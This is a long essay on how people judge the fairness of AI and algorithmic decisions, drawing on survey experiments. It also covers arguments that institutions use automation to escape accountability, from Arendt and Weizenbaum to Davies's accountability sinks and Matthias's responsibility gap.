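Someone who expects a machine to be exact may readily follow its advice until its first mistake, then lose more confidence in it than in a colleague who made the same mistake. People can ignore advice but not a refusal of benefits, so evidence that they like algorithmic advice is only weak evidence that they accept an algorithm's authority to make decisions about them.

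The RAND results suggest that people forgive human errors more easily than AI errors. Only 42% of those who read about human staff at the benefits agency thought the process unfair, even though the agency had refused someone who was legally entitled to the money. People who thought an AI decision unfair also tended to rate humans above AI in general, but people who thought a human decision unfair did not turn against human decision-makers. Some of those who thought the AI decision unfair may already have disliked AI. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is better evidence. About 57% of people who read no AI story agreed that AI decisions need greater oversight, compared with 80% of those who read two.

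The largest gap in the experiment was in the job story, where people objected to the AI far more than to the human staff. A visible error cannot explain this gap, because employers often reject good candidates and nothing in the story showed that anyone had made a mistake.

### Being treated as a category

In 2018, the Pew Research Center asked Americans about a personal finance score, a type of system already in use that combines data on people's behavior and characteristics to help businesses decide whom to offer loans and other deals. Pew's *Public Attitudes Toward Computer Algorithms* reports that 54% thought the score would be effective at identifying good customers, but only 32% thought it would be fair to consumers. At least 22% therefore thought it would work but did not think it fair, and better accuracy alone would be unlikely to satisfy them.

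Respondents explained their objections in their own words. Of the 68% who found the finance score unacceptable, about a quarter thought it violated people's privacy, and a fifth said that online data does not accurately represent a person. Respondents made the second complaint more directly about a score for prisoners seeking parole. Of the 56% who found that score unacceptable, 26% said that every person or circumstance is different and that a program would struggle to capture this. Another 25% said that the program leaves no room for people to change, or that it may not have the best information about them. Only 9% mentioned unfair bias or profiling.

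One woman objected to "determining a person's future based on another person's choices", which is a fair description of how statistical scores work. The lender Earnest, for example, used college default rates to assess applicants. A parole board member who remembers how similar prisoners behaved after release does something similar, though less openly, but the member can notice that a prisoner is unusual if there is time to read the file.

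This evidence is weaker than the RAND experiment because people do not always know why they object. A better test would give everyone the same refusal and vary whether the score used the applicant's own record or the records of similar people. Pew's answers also date from before chatbots. Fewer people may now think that software cannot take circumstances into account, because a language model can read a prisoner's letter and respond to its details, although it would still be drawing on what it had learned from other people.

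### Having no say and getting no reasons

Procedural justice is fairness in how a decision is made, rather than in the result. People tend to accept a loss more readily if they could put their case to someone neutral who gave reasons. An automated decision can fail on each of these points, although a hurried official's decision can too.

*Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making* (Starke and Lünich, 2020) examined whether it matters that elected politicians make the final decision. In April 2019, 572 members of a German-language volunteer panel read about the European Union's annual budget. One group read that EU politicians decide it, another that AI would decide it alone, and a third that AI would propose a budget for politicians to pass. All three groups saw the same pie chart of spending.

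The participants rated three aspects of legitimacy on five-point scales. Input legitimacy meant whether citizens could take part in the decision or influence it. Throughput legitimacy meant whether the process was fair, satisfactory and appropriate. Output legitimacy meant whether the budget would achieve its goals and whether the participant accepted it.

AI deciding alone scored lower than politicians on every measure. The gap was about 0.5 points for input (how much say citizens had) and 0.35 points for both throughput and acceptance of the budget. When politicians had to approve the AI's proposal, the input gap fell to about 0.26 points and the other gaps disappeared. These effects are modest, and politicians themselves scored low on input, averaging 1.9 out of 5.

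People's approval recovered under the mixed arrangement even though they saw it as almost as automated as AI alone, rating it 4.2 out of 5 for automation compared with 4.5. An institution could therefore make a decision look much more legitimate by having a person approve it at the end, even if the AI's output determines almost every case, as SCHUFA's score did for the bank. The experiment concerned a budget, not a decision about one person, so it cannot show that this would work as well for a loan. Its participants were also unusually well educated.

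Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, studied decisions closer to individuals' lives. Their 1,198 UK participants read about tax administration, welfare benefits and the assessment of risk for bail. For each subject, some read how people do the work now. Others read how AI could do it and what benefits it would bring. Some of the AI descriptions added a warning about one of three problems:

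- Dependency: the government could lose the human expertise it needs to manage without AI.
- Contestability: people might not be able to challenge the AI's decisions fully.
- Assessability: it could be hard to see how the AI reached its decisions, and there were concerns about data privacy.

Without a warning, AI raised trust in the government from 3.2 to 3.7 on a seven-point scale. It also increased people's sense of losing control by about 0.4 points, measured partly by agreement that "anonymous forces" make the decisions that affect one's life. People can apparently welcome a more efficient tax office and still feel that they have less control over it.

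Each of the three warnings lowered trust below its level for human staff and raised the feeling of losing control from 4.1 to about 5.4. Around two-thirds of those who read a warning wanted the state to use less AI. The warnings had similar effects, so the results do not show that being unable to appeal matters more to people than not getting an explanation.

No group in the study read about a human office whose decisions were equally hard to understand or challenge. Most people would presumably dislike that too. The study is therefore good evidence that people object to decisions they cannot challenge, but weaker evidence that they object more when a machine makes them.

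Treyger and colleagues asked respondents what they would do if the decision in the story happened to them. Those who thought it unfair did not seem more likely to give up when AI had made the decision, even though it may be unclear whom to complain to about a machine. For the benefits claim, 87% of those in this group who read about AI said they would probably file a complaint or appeal, compared with 80% of those who read about human staff. For the job, the figures were 49% and 46%, which is not a significant difference, although more people who read about AI said they would join a class action.

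These percentages understate the difference, because many more people thought the AI decision was unfair. Of everyone who read about AI refusing the benefits, about 61% thought the decision was unfair and said they would probably complain or appeal (0.70 × 0.87). For human staff, the figure was about 33%.

Answering a survey takes much less effort than filing an appeal, which can mean finding the right office, meeting a deadline and working out what the software got wrong. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that people will treat an automated refusal as nobody's fault and accept it.

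### Distrust of the institution

People may also judge a system by the organization that runs it. In *Governmental AI projects and perceived trustworthiness*, Kleizen, van Dooren and Verhoest tested whether the Belgian government could win people's trust by describing its safeguards. In two experiments, all participants read about three federal AI projects, which would spot damaged roads, predict tax fraud and track crowds at events through people's phones. They also read that experts had raised questions about privacy and that it is not always clear why a complex program makes a decision.

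Some participants then read about protections. In the first experiment, these included supervision by independent data lawyers, a promise that decisions would be fully explainable, and limits on the data used. In the second, they included review of every result by civil servants who understand AI, checks for discrimination, and secure data storage.

The protections made little difference to people's views. Information about fairness and security may have helped slightly in the second experiment, but that result was not robust. Existing attitudes predicted the answers far better. People who worried about privacy or reported discrimination trusted and supported the projects less, while those who trusted the government were more willing to give it their data. One participant recalled losing benefits because a computer had swapped a date between them and their mother, and a paragraph about data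 lawyers is unlikely to outweigh an experience like that.

Warnings had large effects in the UK, while reassurances had almost none in Belgium. One likely reason is that the Belgian reassurances were promises from the government, which people who distrust it have little reason to believe. The Belgian participants had also just read about the experts' concerns. It is harder to explain why human evaluation did not help, since politicians' approval helped so much in Starke and Lünich's experiment. But that experiment compared politicians' approval with AI deciding alone, a possibility the Belgian descriptions never mentioned. Many Belgian participants may have assumed that civil servants would be involved anyway.

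*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviews 251 studies and concludes that trust in an institution can stand in for confidence in its AI. For example, a patient may trust diagnostic software because she trusts the health system. Only about 12% of the studies were survey experiments, and nearly 60% were ordinary surveys. A survey can show that people who trust their government also trust its AI, but this may be because some people are more trusting in general.

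Trust in an institution can also lead people to accept many false alarms. Wernick, Söderholm and Medlar (2025), in *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance*, surveyed 1,550 adults in Finland about software that checks airline passengers' booking data for signs of terrorism or serious crime. They estimated that, for the sake of safety, the public would let such a system flag 14.7% of innocent travelers in air travel and 9.7% in sea travel.

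Wernick and colleagues note that a system with 99.9% accuracy would wrongly flag about 500,000 people a year in the European Union. With the same number of passengers, an error rate of 14.7% would mean more than 70 million people wrongly flagged. Finns may accept such error rates because they have high trust in their police and other authorities. They may also think little about harm to other people, or may not have worked out how many people the percentage represents. A survey in one country is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

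People's objections probably also depend on how they expect a human to treat them. In Pew's 2018 survey, 45% of Black and 47% of Hispanic Americans thought the finance score was fair, compared with 25% of white Americans. In the RAND experiment, the gap in perceived unfairness between AI and human recruiters was 45 points among non-Hispanic white respondents and 37 points among everyone else. Someone who expects prejudice from a recruiter or bank manager has less to lose when software takes over. But 61% of Black Americans thought the parole score was unfair, compared with 49% of white and 38% of Hispanic Americans. Black respondents may have expected the software to learn from arrests and convictions that they already considered unjust.

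### When people think AI is fairer

Experiments on workplace decisions, however, suggest that people sometimes see an AI as fairer than a human manager. *For Me or Against Me* (Choi and Chao, 2024) reports six studies with 2,794 participants, most of whom imagined being an employee whose case went to either a human resources manager or an AI system. In one study, the participant and a colleague disagreed over who deserved credit for a project and a bonus. Participants who won rated the manager and the AI as equally fair, but those who lost rated the AI as fairer by about half a point on a seven-point scale. People who thought the decision-maker was fairer also found the decision more acceptable.

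A similar pattern appeared when an employee had caused a car accident while speeding to cover a colleague's shift. The AI's advantage appeared when the company fired the employee, but not when it suspended the employee for three months or imposed no penalty.

In another study, 218 students did a real task, clicking on dots as they appeared on a screen. The researchers told all of them, whatever their scores, that they had to do five more practice rounds. Students who believed that AI had assessed them rated the assessor as fairer than did those who believed a research assistant had, and higher fairness ratings went with better scores in the final round. Choi and Chao linked the difference in fairness ratings to the belief that AI has no emotions. Pew's respondents complained that a program could not appreciate a person's circumstances, but the same lack of feeling is reassuring to someone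 who fears that the boss is holding a grudge.

In the last study, Choi and Chao told some participants that AI can learn to copy human managers' biased decisions. They conclude that this warning removed most of the AI's advantage, but their figures support that only loosely. Their coefficients compare each group with the average of all three. Fairness ratings were 0.14 points above average for AI without the warning and 0.01 above for AI with it, which implies 0.15 below for the manager. The warning seems to have cut the AI's lead over the manager from about 0.29 points to 0.16. The published tests do not directly establish whether the warning caused that fall or whether the remaining lead is real.

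Choi and Chao suggest that people respond differently when they stand to lose something they have, such as a job, than when they hope to gain something. They think people who hope to gain something distinguish between AI and humans mainly when the result is good. The RAND experiment does not fit this well, because its job seeker hoped to gain something and got a bad result, yet respondents thought the AI much less fair than the human staff.

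A better explanation may be how much the person seems to deserve the decision. Treyger and colleagues told respondents that the job seeker was very well qualified and that the benefits claimant was eligible, so both refusals looked wrong. In Choi and Chao's stories, it was unclear which colleague deserved the bonus, and the employee who lost a job had been speeding. People may assume that AI is worse than a human at recognizing someone who deserves to succeed, but better at settling a dispute without favoritism.

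The respondents also differed in whether they were judging their own treatment or someone else's. Choi and Chao's participants imagined losing to a colleague, or being punished, under a manager who might dislike them. RAND's respondents judged what had happened to a stranger, who had no rival and no history with the recruiters. None of these experiments varied both the point of view and how deserving the person was, so they cannot show which mattered more.

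The subject of a decision does not by itself determine whether people think a human or an algorithm is fairer. Treyger and colleagues cite earlier research in which people thought algorithms were fairer than humans for university admissions, and other research in which they thought humans were fairer for criminal justice and personnel decisions. Choi and Chao also studied personnel decisions but found the reverse.

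Their finding suggests that AI doesn't always make bad news harder to accept. If employees resent a dismissal less when they think AI decided it, an employer has a reason to let software make the decision, or to say that it did. Employees may then accept a biased decision that they would have challenged from a manager.

### How far ignorance explains the distrust

Some distrust rests on mistakes. People who want the most accurate forecast choose badly if they reject an algorithm after one error and rely on a less accurate human instead. Starke and Lünich's participants also thought the EU budget slightly less likely to achieve its goals (by 0.22 points out of 5) when AI had set it. The allocation was identical, so nothing in the budget itself can explain the difference.

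*Key Factors Affecting European Reactions to AI* (2023) reports that more educated Europeans have more positive attitudes toward AI, in both full and flawed democracies. Educated people also tend to have better jobs and more trust in institutions, so this does not show that knowledge causes the positive attitudes.

Ignorance does not seem to be the main cause, because information often made people in these experiments more critical of AI. UK participants became much more critical when they read about AI's effects on appeals and expertise. In the RAND survey, people with higher computer literacy were more likely to think that technology will improve AI's decisions, but also more likely to want oversight and to think some decisions too important for AI.

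Lack of knowledge can also make people too accepting. The Finns who tolerated a 14.7% error rate might have objected if the question had given the number of innocent travelers affected. Choi and Chao think many people trust AI to be impartial because they do not know that it can learn human biases.

People have also blamed ignorance for distrust of vaccines and genetically modified food. According to a commentary in IPS Journal, the share of Americans who considered genetically modified food safe fell to 27% by 2020, although about 88% of scientists in one survey thought it was. The share of Americans who called vaccination "extremely important" fell from 64% in 2001 to 40% in 2024. The commentary attributes the fall in confidence in vaccines less to new evidence than to declining trust in drug companies, regulators and sources of information. Most people cannot evaluate a clinical trial,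 so they have to decide whom to believe.

Something similar probably happens with AI, since few people can inspect an insurer's model. The Belgian results fit this, because people's existing views mattered more than what they read about the projects. But the commentary is an opinion piece and does not test its explanation against others.

The comparison is also limited because detailed research shows that approved vaccines and genetically modified foods are generally safe, but no comparable body of evidence shows that automated decisions are generally fair. Someone who thinks those vaccines or foods are generally dangerous is factually wrong, whereas Earnest's models and Michigan's benefits system suggest that some automated decisions are unfair. Treyger and colleagues recount that Michigan's software produced thousands of false fraud findings between 2013 and 2015, and that the state was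 still repairing the damage years later. An insurer or welfare agency can also configure its software to flag reasons to refuse claims, and someone who distrusts its motives is not misunderstanding the technology.

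## The claim that AI lets the powerful avoid accountability

Someone who distrusts an insurer's software may suspect that the insurer simply wants to pay out less. A more specific suspicion is that insurers, employers and governments use AI so that nobody has to answer for their decisions. Writers have made accusations like this about computers since at least the 1970s, but they do not all mean the same thing. The claim has three main versions:

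- Motive: leaders adopt AI in order to escape blame.
- Effect: leaders escape blame when they use AI, whatever their reason for adopting it.
- Old bureaucracy: AI gets the blame for what ordinary bureaucracy already does.

If a welfare director buys software because she expects to refuse many claims and wants to be able to blame the computer, her case fits the motive version. If she buys it only to clear a backlog, but claimants can no longer find anyone able to reverse a wrong refusal, the effect version is true and the motive version is false. If claimants couldn't find anyone when clerks used paper files either, the software has changed little, and the old-bureaucracy version fits best.

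### Arendt on rule by nobody

In an essay for The New York Review of Books, the political philosopher Hannah Arendt argued that a fully developed bureaucracy leaves people with nobody to argue with, take a grievance to or put pressure on. She called this "a tyranny without a tyrant" and thought it helped explain the student rebellions in East and West in the late 1960s. The Marginalian's *Hannah Arendt on How Bureaucracy Fuels Violence* (2013) quotes a stronger passage from her book *On Violence*, in which she argues that if tyranny is government that does not have to account for itself, rule by nobody is the most tyrannical kind, because there is no one who can be asked to account for it.

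Arendt thought that bureaucracy grew because bigger countries need more administration, and that everyone under it was "equally powerless". She did not accuse leaders of hiding behind it. Her essay therefore does not fully match the modern claim that powerful people gain from the arrangement.

Arendt's earlier work fits this claim better. Berkowitz (2022), in *The Bureaucratic Danger in Academia*, explains that Arendt respected competent civil servants but saw the bureaucracies of colonial India, Egypt and Algeria as a way to dominate foreign peoples outside the law. Those administrators had great personal power and few legal limits.

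### Weizenbaum and Nissenbaum on computers

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote ELIZA, one of the first chatbots, in the mid-1960s. His paper *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (Weizenbaum, 1972) made a complaint like Arendt's about military computer systems, including those that selected targets in Vietnam. Teams of programmers built such systems over many years, and most of the programmers had moved on by the time the systems came into use. By then nobody understood a whole system, so decisions followed rules that no one could state. The rules were also hard to change, because any substantial change was likely to break the system.

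Weizenbaum concluded that policy makers had "abdicated their decision-making responsibility to a technology they don't understand", and that no human was still responsible for "what the machine says". His father used to settle arguments by saying "it is written", but Weizenbaum could at least read the text, imagine its author and disagree. He thought the Pentagon's systems had no author he could disagree with.

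He was describing an effect of using computers, not a deliberate attempt to hide behind them. In his account, policy makers were under the illusion that they were still making the decisions. He also did not think responsibility had really disappeared, only that officials had stopped behaving as though they were responsible. Later in the article he insists that computer scientists are responsible for what they do, and he calls "if I don't do it, someone else will" a thoroughly immoral position.

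Weizenbaum's better-known book, *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), has a different main argument. In the part of the preface printed in the magazine Computers and People (1976), he argues that computers ought not to do some tasks, whether or not they can. Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, also describes the book as being about the immorality of giving computers tasks that only humans should do. On that view, it could be wrong to let a program sentence criminals even if a judge answered publicly for every sentence. Weizenbaum also writes in the preface that people began remaking the world in the computer's image long before electronic computers existed, which gives the old-bureaucracy version some support.

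In her 1996 essay *Accountability in a Computerized Society*, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum identified four barriers to accountability: many people contribute to a system, developers treat bugs as inevitable, people blame the computer, and software companies own their products while refusing liability for them. She used "accountability" to mean answering for harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* distinguishes this from a legal duty to pay for the harm.

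Nissenbaum returned to the subject in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Moss and colleagues, 2022), which explains why people blame computers. Computers now do jobs that people in positions of responsibility once did, so a computer is often the most obvious cause when something goes wrong. Once people have found one explanation, they tend to underestimate the part other people played. Nissenbaum compares this to blaming a bullet for a shooting, since the bullet helped cause the injury but did not intend anything.

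Cooper and colleagues also describe a more technical excuse. Suppose engineers show that a program for detecting tumors is right 94% of the time. When it misses a patient's tumor, they can say it is performing as expected. But the 94% partly results from choices people made when they built the program, and somebody decided it was good enough to use on patients.

Cooper and colleagues write that people can shift blame away from themselves or their companies deliberately or by accident. Even deliberate blame shifting does not prove that a company adopted AI to avoid accountability, because the company may have bought the system to save money and thought of blaming it only after something went wrong.

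### Scores, consultants and accountability sinks

In the 2010s, critics turned from military computers to the scores that companies and governments give ordinary people. The mathematician Cathy O'Neil argued in *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016) that many of the models behind these scores are opaque, widespread and harmful, and that the people they misjudge often have no way to appeal. She was mostly concerned with the models' effects, and accepted that some of the people who built them had good intentions.

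In *Automating Inequality* (2018), the political scientist Virginia Eubanks studied automated systems for welfare, housing and child protection. She argued that they give Americans enough distance from poor people to make inhumane decisions about them. In her account, ordinary voters avoid responsibility this way, as do officials. She compared the systems to nineteenth-century poorhouses, treating them as new tools for an old practice.

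Izdebski (2022) accuses officials more directly, writing in *Automated (Un)accountability* that politicians are introducing computer systems that make it even harder to hold them to account. He says that systems for checking household waste or enrolling children in kindergarten seem to give officials an excuse to avoid responsibility, which he calls a "convenient escape". But officials may have bought the systems for other reasons, even if the excuse is convenient.

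An editorial in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2021) makes a similar accusation about the algorithm behind the UK's disputed school grades in 2020. The editorial argues that the algorithm almost certainly did what people had told it to do, yet those people could "deftly divert responsibility to the machine" and keep their positions. However, Sally Collier, who ran England's exam regulator, resigned the same month the grades came out.

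In a 2023 essay for the *New Yorker*, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang compared AI to the management consulting firm McKinsey. He argued that bosses hire consultants partly to avoid blame, because they can then say they were following independent, expert advice. According to Chiang, companies already use AI this way, claiming that they are only following the algorithm even though they commissioned it. He then asked whether anything can keep AI "from being another version of McKinsey" (quoted in Schneier on Security, *Ted Chiang on the Risks of AI*, 2023).

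Chiang comes closer to the motive version than most of the others, at least when he writes about consultants. But if bosses could already hire consultants to help them escape blame, they did not need AI for that. AI may still make the excuse more effective in one respect. A court or parliament can summon consultants, ask what they advised and embarrass them. If a company replaces its consultants with a model, investigators have fewer people to question, although the executives who asked for the advice are still there.

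The economist Dan Davies mostly leaves motives out of *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024). His term "accountability sink" roughly means an arrangement that stops complaints from reaching anyone who could change the decision. Working Library's *Accountability sinks* illustrates the idea with a hotel company. An executive cuts the cleaning staff to improve the accounts, and a guest later arrives to find the room isn't ready. The clerk can offer a voucher but not a room, and the guest has no way to tell the executive what the cut has done.

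McCay, who interviewed Dan Davies, reports in *Dan Davies, "The Unaccountability Machine"* that Davies's book is not about individual moral failures. Davies thinks organizations have industrialized decisions, replacing a leader who takes responsibility with procedures and standard criteria. According to the publisher's description (Chicago Reference, *The Unaccountability Machine*), these arrangements lead to outcomes that nobody involved seems to want.

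In one of Davies's examples, which involves no algorithm, Fox News repeatedly broadcast false stories about the voting machine company Dominion. Apparently nobody at Fox explicitly decided to lie, but employees understood that they had to keep the audience, and the stories followed from that. Fox still paid Dominion $787.5 million in a 2023 settlement. A lawsuit can make an organization pay even when it is hard to find who made the decision.

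A Working Library concludes that organizations were already good at avoiding accountability, that AI expands this ability, and that methods that have failed to hold a corporation to account are unlikely to work better against an algorithm. This is close to the old-bureaucracy version of the claim but not identical, because an old practice can become much more common when software makes it easy.

### Why people with different politics make the claim

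In 2025 and 2026, people with little else in common were making versions of the claim. The writer Cory Doctorow, a left-wing critic of technology companies, argued in late 2025 that a radiologist who checks an AI's work is really there to take the blame for its mistakes. In his version, leaders avoid accountability by blaming an employee instead of the machine.

Unions have made a related argument about managers. In 2025 the California Labor Federation sponsored the No Robo Bosses Act, a bill to stop employers from relying solely on software to discipline or fire workers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. People can support such a rule without believing that employers buy software to escape blame, if they think a fired worker should be able to argue with a person.

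The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a document on AI and human intelligence, teaches that ultimate responsibility for decisions made with AI must rest with people. It does not accuse anyone of avoiding that responsibility. *Tyranny of Nobody*, published in the conservative religious magazine *First Things*, takes up Arendt's argument that nobody is responsible in a bureaucracy, so protesters attack "the System" instead. It is about government offices, but a reader could easily apply it to software.

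The secular right often worries about who controls AI. In a March 2026 article for The Blaze, a conservative outlet, Donald Kendal asks who designs these systems, whose values they contain and who is accountable when they fail. Kendal says the left has long distrusted big corporations, while the right came to distrust technology and finance companies after disputes over social media censorship and the use of corporate power for political causes. He lists other reasons for hostility to AI, including job losses, science fiction and the industry's own warnings about extinction.

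These groups can agree on the claim partly because "the powerful" can mean different people to each of them. A union member may think of an employer, a conservative may think of a social media company or a government agency, and a socialist may think of shareholders. The surveys of Republicans and Democrats are consistent with this, since each party's confidence in AI seems to depend partly on who is president.

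Many people have also spent an afternoon trying to find someone at an insurer or a government office who could fix a mistake. People of any politics can have that experience, and the claim offers an explanation for it. But agreement about the explanation can hide disagreement about what to do. Kendal wants AI companies to commit to free speech and individual liberty, which would do little for a worker who wants to challenge a dismissal.

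### The premises

The motive version depends on five premises:

1. The decision passes through a system.
2. The system cannot answer for the decision.
3. Nobody makes the people who chose the system answer for it.
4. Those people benefit from not having to answer.
5. They chose the system for that reason.

The effect version does not depend on the last premise. People who hold the old-bureaucracy version may accept that nobody is held accountable for the decision, but they deny that the AI system is the cause.

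#### The decision passes through a system

Records of how often employees overruled the system, and how long they spent on each case, would help show whether its output settled the decisions. In the SCHUFA case, a poor score almost always led to a refusal, which is good evidence that the score settled the decision. If loan officers often reached different decisions from the same score, that would be evidence against it.

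Companies sometimes deny that software made a decision. In a lawsuit over denied medical care, the insurer UnitedHealth maintains that its software was only a guide and that human reviewers made every coverage decision. This fits poorly with the simplest version of the claim about motive, that companies buy AI so they can blame it. A company might still find it useful to blame the software when dealing with customers, even if it blames an employee in court.

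Naming an employee as responsible for a decision does not show that the employee made a real judgment. *The Decision No One Authored* gives the example of a recruiter who uses a decision-support system. The firm can identify her, so she is formally accountable for the decision. But she may not have evaluated the candidate herself, in which case she can explain very little when questioned.

#### The system cannot answer for it

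This premise is the easiest to defend because, as Johnson argues, a system cannot face consequences. It may also be unable to take in an objection. *Responsibility and Automated Decision Making* (2023), a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, points out that a computer can use only the kinds of data it is equipped to receive. A loan applicant with an unusual but relevant fact may have nowhere to enter it.

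Language models can take in almost any fact that an applicant types. An investigator could test whether this affects decisions by submitting new evidence and checking whether the decision changes when it should. But if the lender has not given its chatbot the power to reverse a refusal, giving it new evidence will not change the decision, even if the applicant finds the conversation more pleasant.

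#### Nobody makes the people who chose it answer

Much of the disagreement is about this premise. Davies proposes that people can be accountable for a decision exactly to the extent that they can change it. By that rule, an executive who can replace the software can still be accountable for what it does, but a clerk who can't change it cannot. The executive is still responsible, and the remaining question is whether anyone can make them answer for the software's decisions.

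Evidence for the premise would be a series of serious failures after which no senior person explained what happened, lost a job or paid anything. Resignations, settlements and successful appeals would count against it. But leaders avoided blame before computers too, since committees, consultants and long chains of command made it hard to work out who had decided something, so the best test would compare how the same office handled similar mistakes before and after it adopted an AI system.

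Automation could make leaders easier to hold to account. The student lender Earnest had to record its scorecard's variables and weights, and Massachusetts could describe them in detail years later. An attorney general would have much less to examine if an underwriter had acted on unspoken prejudice. But such records help only people who can demand to see them, which refused applicants could not do.

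#### They benefit from not having to answer

This premise requires leaders to gain from the lack of accountability itself, for instance by keeping a job or a budget that they would have lost if people had blamed them. Saving money through automation is not enough. Researchers can test in experiments whether people blame leaders less when a machine is involved.

Accountability sinks can also hurt leaders. The hotel executive doesn't hear that the rooms aren't ready, so the company may keep losing guests without knowing why. Davies argues that organizations produce results nobody wants, which is a reason to doubt that accountability sinks serve the people at the top for long. An executive who expects to leave in two years might still benefit.

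#### They chose it for that reason

Organizations may use AI to save money and time rather than to avoid accountability. A lender with thousands of applications has good reason to score them by computer even if its executives are willing to answer for every refusal. Cost can also explain why the people affected can't reach anyone, because staff who handle complaints are expensive. A company may therefore rely on a chatbot and leave letters unanswered whether it wants to save money or avoid blame.

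An organization's refusal to adopt a safeguard is more revealing when the safeguard would cost almost nothing. Earnest could have cheaply added the reasons that Massachusetts says were missing from its drop-down menu, so cost is a poor explanation for their absence. Carelessness is a better explanation, and the settlement does not establish that anyone meant to conceal the real reasons.

Internal emails or purchasing documents in which leaders discuss who will take the blame would be much stronger evidence that they use AI to avoid accountability than a refusal to let outsiders inspect a system. Cooper and colleagues note that suppliers reject independent audits by saying the audits would reveal trade secrets. A company might do this to avoid scrutiny, to keep rivals from copying its product, or both.

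Leaders often have several motives at once. The bosses Chiang describes want to carry out an unpopular plan and to have someone else take the blame. One way to test how much avoiding blame mattered is to ask whether they would still have chosen the system if they had expected to answer for its decisions as fully as for their own. If they would have, avoiding blame was at most an added benefit.

### When the claim becomes unfalsifiable

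The claim becomes unfalsifiable when its supporters treat everything a company could do as evidence for it. They say the company is evading responsibility if it blames its algorithm, and sacrificing an employee to protect the executives if it says the employee decided. They dismiss an apology from the chief executive as public relations and a new appeals office as a way to absorb complaints. Any one of these accusations may be true, but a critic who would make them all regardless of the facts could never find out that a company is innocent.

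Inferring the motive from the benefit causes a similar problem. A manager who receives fewer complaints after automating an office has benefited, but possibly because the office made fewer mistakes.

Critics can avoid this by deciding in advance what would count against the claim. If leaders adopt AI to escape blame, they should be keener to automate decisions that make people angry, such as cutting benefits, than decisions that would save as much money to automate but upset nobody. They should also object to cheap measures that make them easier to blame, such as printing the name of a responsible executive on every refusal letter. If neither prediction held, the motive version would be hard to defend.

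Colorado's new law could provide another test, although an imperfect one. If companies there use less automated decision technology once the law takes effect, they might have valued the chance to avoid accountability, or compliance might have made the technology too expensive. A rule that made executives answer for automated decisions but added almost no paperwork would better distinguish between these explanations.

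The old-bureaucracy version can also become unfalsifiable if its supporters respond to every automated failure by saying that human offices have always behaved that way. They should be prepared to change their minds if, after an office adopts an automated system, wrongly refused claimants wait longer for a correction or fewer of them reach someone who can make one.

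## Concepts for how responsibility gets lost

Critics who say that nobody answers for an automated decision may mean that too many people had a part in it, or that one person made it and is blaming the computer. Writers on technology and government have different names for these situations. Six of these names are common in arguments about AI, and an invented welfare agency can show how they differ.

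### The fraud-screening example

Suppose a benefits agency screens 100,000 claimants, of whom 1,000 (1%) are cheating and 99,000 are honest. Its software gives each person a score and flags everyone above a threshold. It catches 900 of the cheats (90%) and wrongly flags 4,950 of the honest claimants (5%). The agency then stops payments to all 5,850 people flagged, about 85% of whom are innocent (4,950 ÷ 5,850).

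The agency can truthfully say in a press release that the same system is 95% accurate, because it is right about 900 cheats and 94,050 honest people out of 100,000 claimants. A program that flagged nobody would be 99% accurate, because it would be wrong only about the 1,000 cheats. An employee who hears "95% accurate" could easily assume that a flagged claimant is 95% likely to be cheating, when the real figure is about 15%.

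In the simplest version of the story, the agency's director chooses the threshold herself, knows and publishes the error rates, and reads the appeals. This may still be a terrible way to treat 4,950 honest people, but everyone knows she is responsible for it. None of the six concepts applies until these facts about her change.

### Many hands

Suppose the director did not choose the threshold. A policy team asked for software that catches 90% of cheats. The developer supplied a default threshold that met this target, the purchasing office accepted it, and the IT department connected the flags to the payment system. Each of them helped cause 4,950 false accusations, but none of them chose that number or asked what it would be.

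The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) argued that when many officials contribute to a decision in different ways, it is difficult to hold any one of them morally responsible for it. He called this the problem of many hands.

In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) argues that people are responsible for an outcome if they helped cause it and did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. He accepts few of the usual excuses. "Someone else would have done it" cannot excuse one official without excusing all of them. "I had no choice" usually means that the official did not choose the options, and there may still have been a better one. Ignorance is no excuse if it was deliberate or negligent. An executive who did not foresee the exact mistake is still responsible if she should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely.

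By this standard, the director is partly to blame even though she never saw the threshold. Anyone who buys fraud-detection software should ask how many honest people it will flag. The IT department has a better excuse if nobody told it how often the flags were wrong.

Thompson accepts that blaming individuals may not account for all of the harm. Thousands of people losing their rent money is much worse than any one careless signature, and the blame for all the signatures together may still not add up to the harm. He therefore wants organizations to appoint people in advance who have enough knowledge and independence to look for faults in how the organization works. It will then be clear whom to blame if they fail.

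Sometimes investigators could name individuals but prefer not to. Thompson gives the example of the September 11 commission, which deliberately avoided blaming individuals. One of its chairs later said that a list of bad actors would have blown the commission apart.

AI increases the number of people and organizations involved in a decision. An agency may adapt a general-purpose model that a company trained, using data and software from other organizations. Cooper and colleagues say this makes it hard to find which part caused a harm and who should answer for it, but they regard tracing the cause as a technical problem that people can work on.

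### The responsibility gap

Now suppose the system wrongly flagged only 1% of honest claimants, or 990 people, when the agency first tested it. The software kept learning from new cases, and six months later it was flagging 5%. If nobody could have predicted this change, it may be wrong to blame anyone for the 3,960 additional accusations.

Andreas Matthias argues in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose what to do. With an ordinary machine, the operator is responsible if it works as the manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible if it is faulty. A machine that keeps learning while in use may fit neither case, because its rules change after it leaves the factory. It also learns partly by trial and error, so some mistakes are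 unavoidable.

One of Matthias's examples is an elevator that adapts to the traffic in an office building and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. The executive misses a meeting, which costs the company a lot of money. Nobody programmed the elevator to do this, and Matthias thinks the manufacturer could not have predicted it.

A common objection is that responsibility gaps do not exist, because someone always chose to use the system. Matthias anticipated part of this. He grants that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such elevators without a proper warning, but he separates this from responsibility for what one elevator did on one day. He adds that there may have been no safer kind to sell. When the risks are known, he thinks society has decided to accept them for the benefits. He also says that statistics about how well elevators usually perform do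 not settle who is responsible for a particular error.

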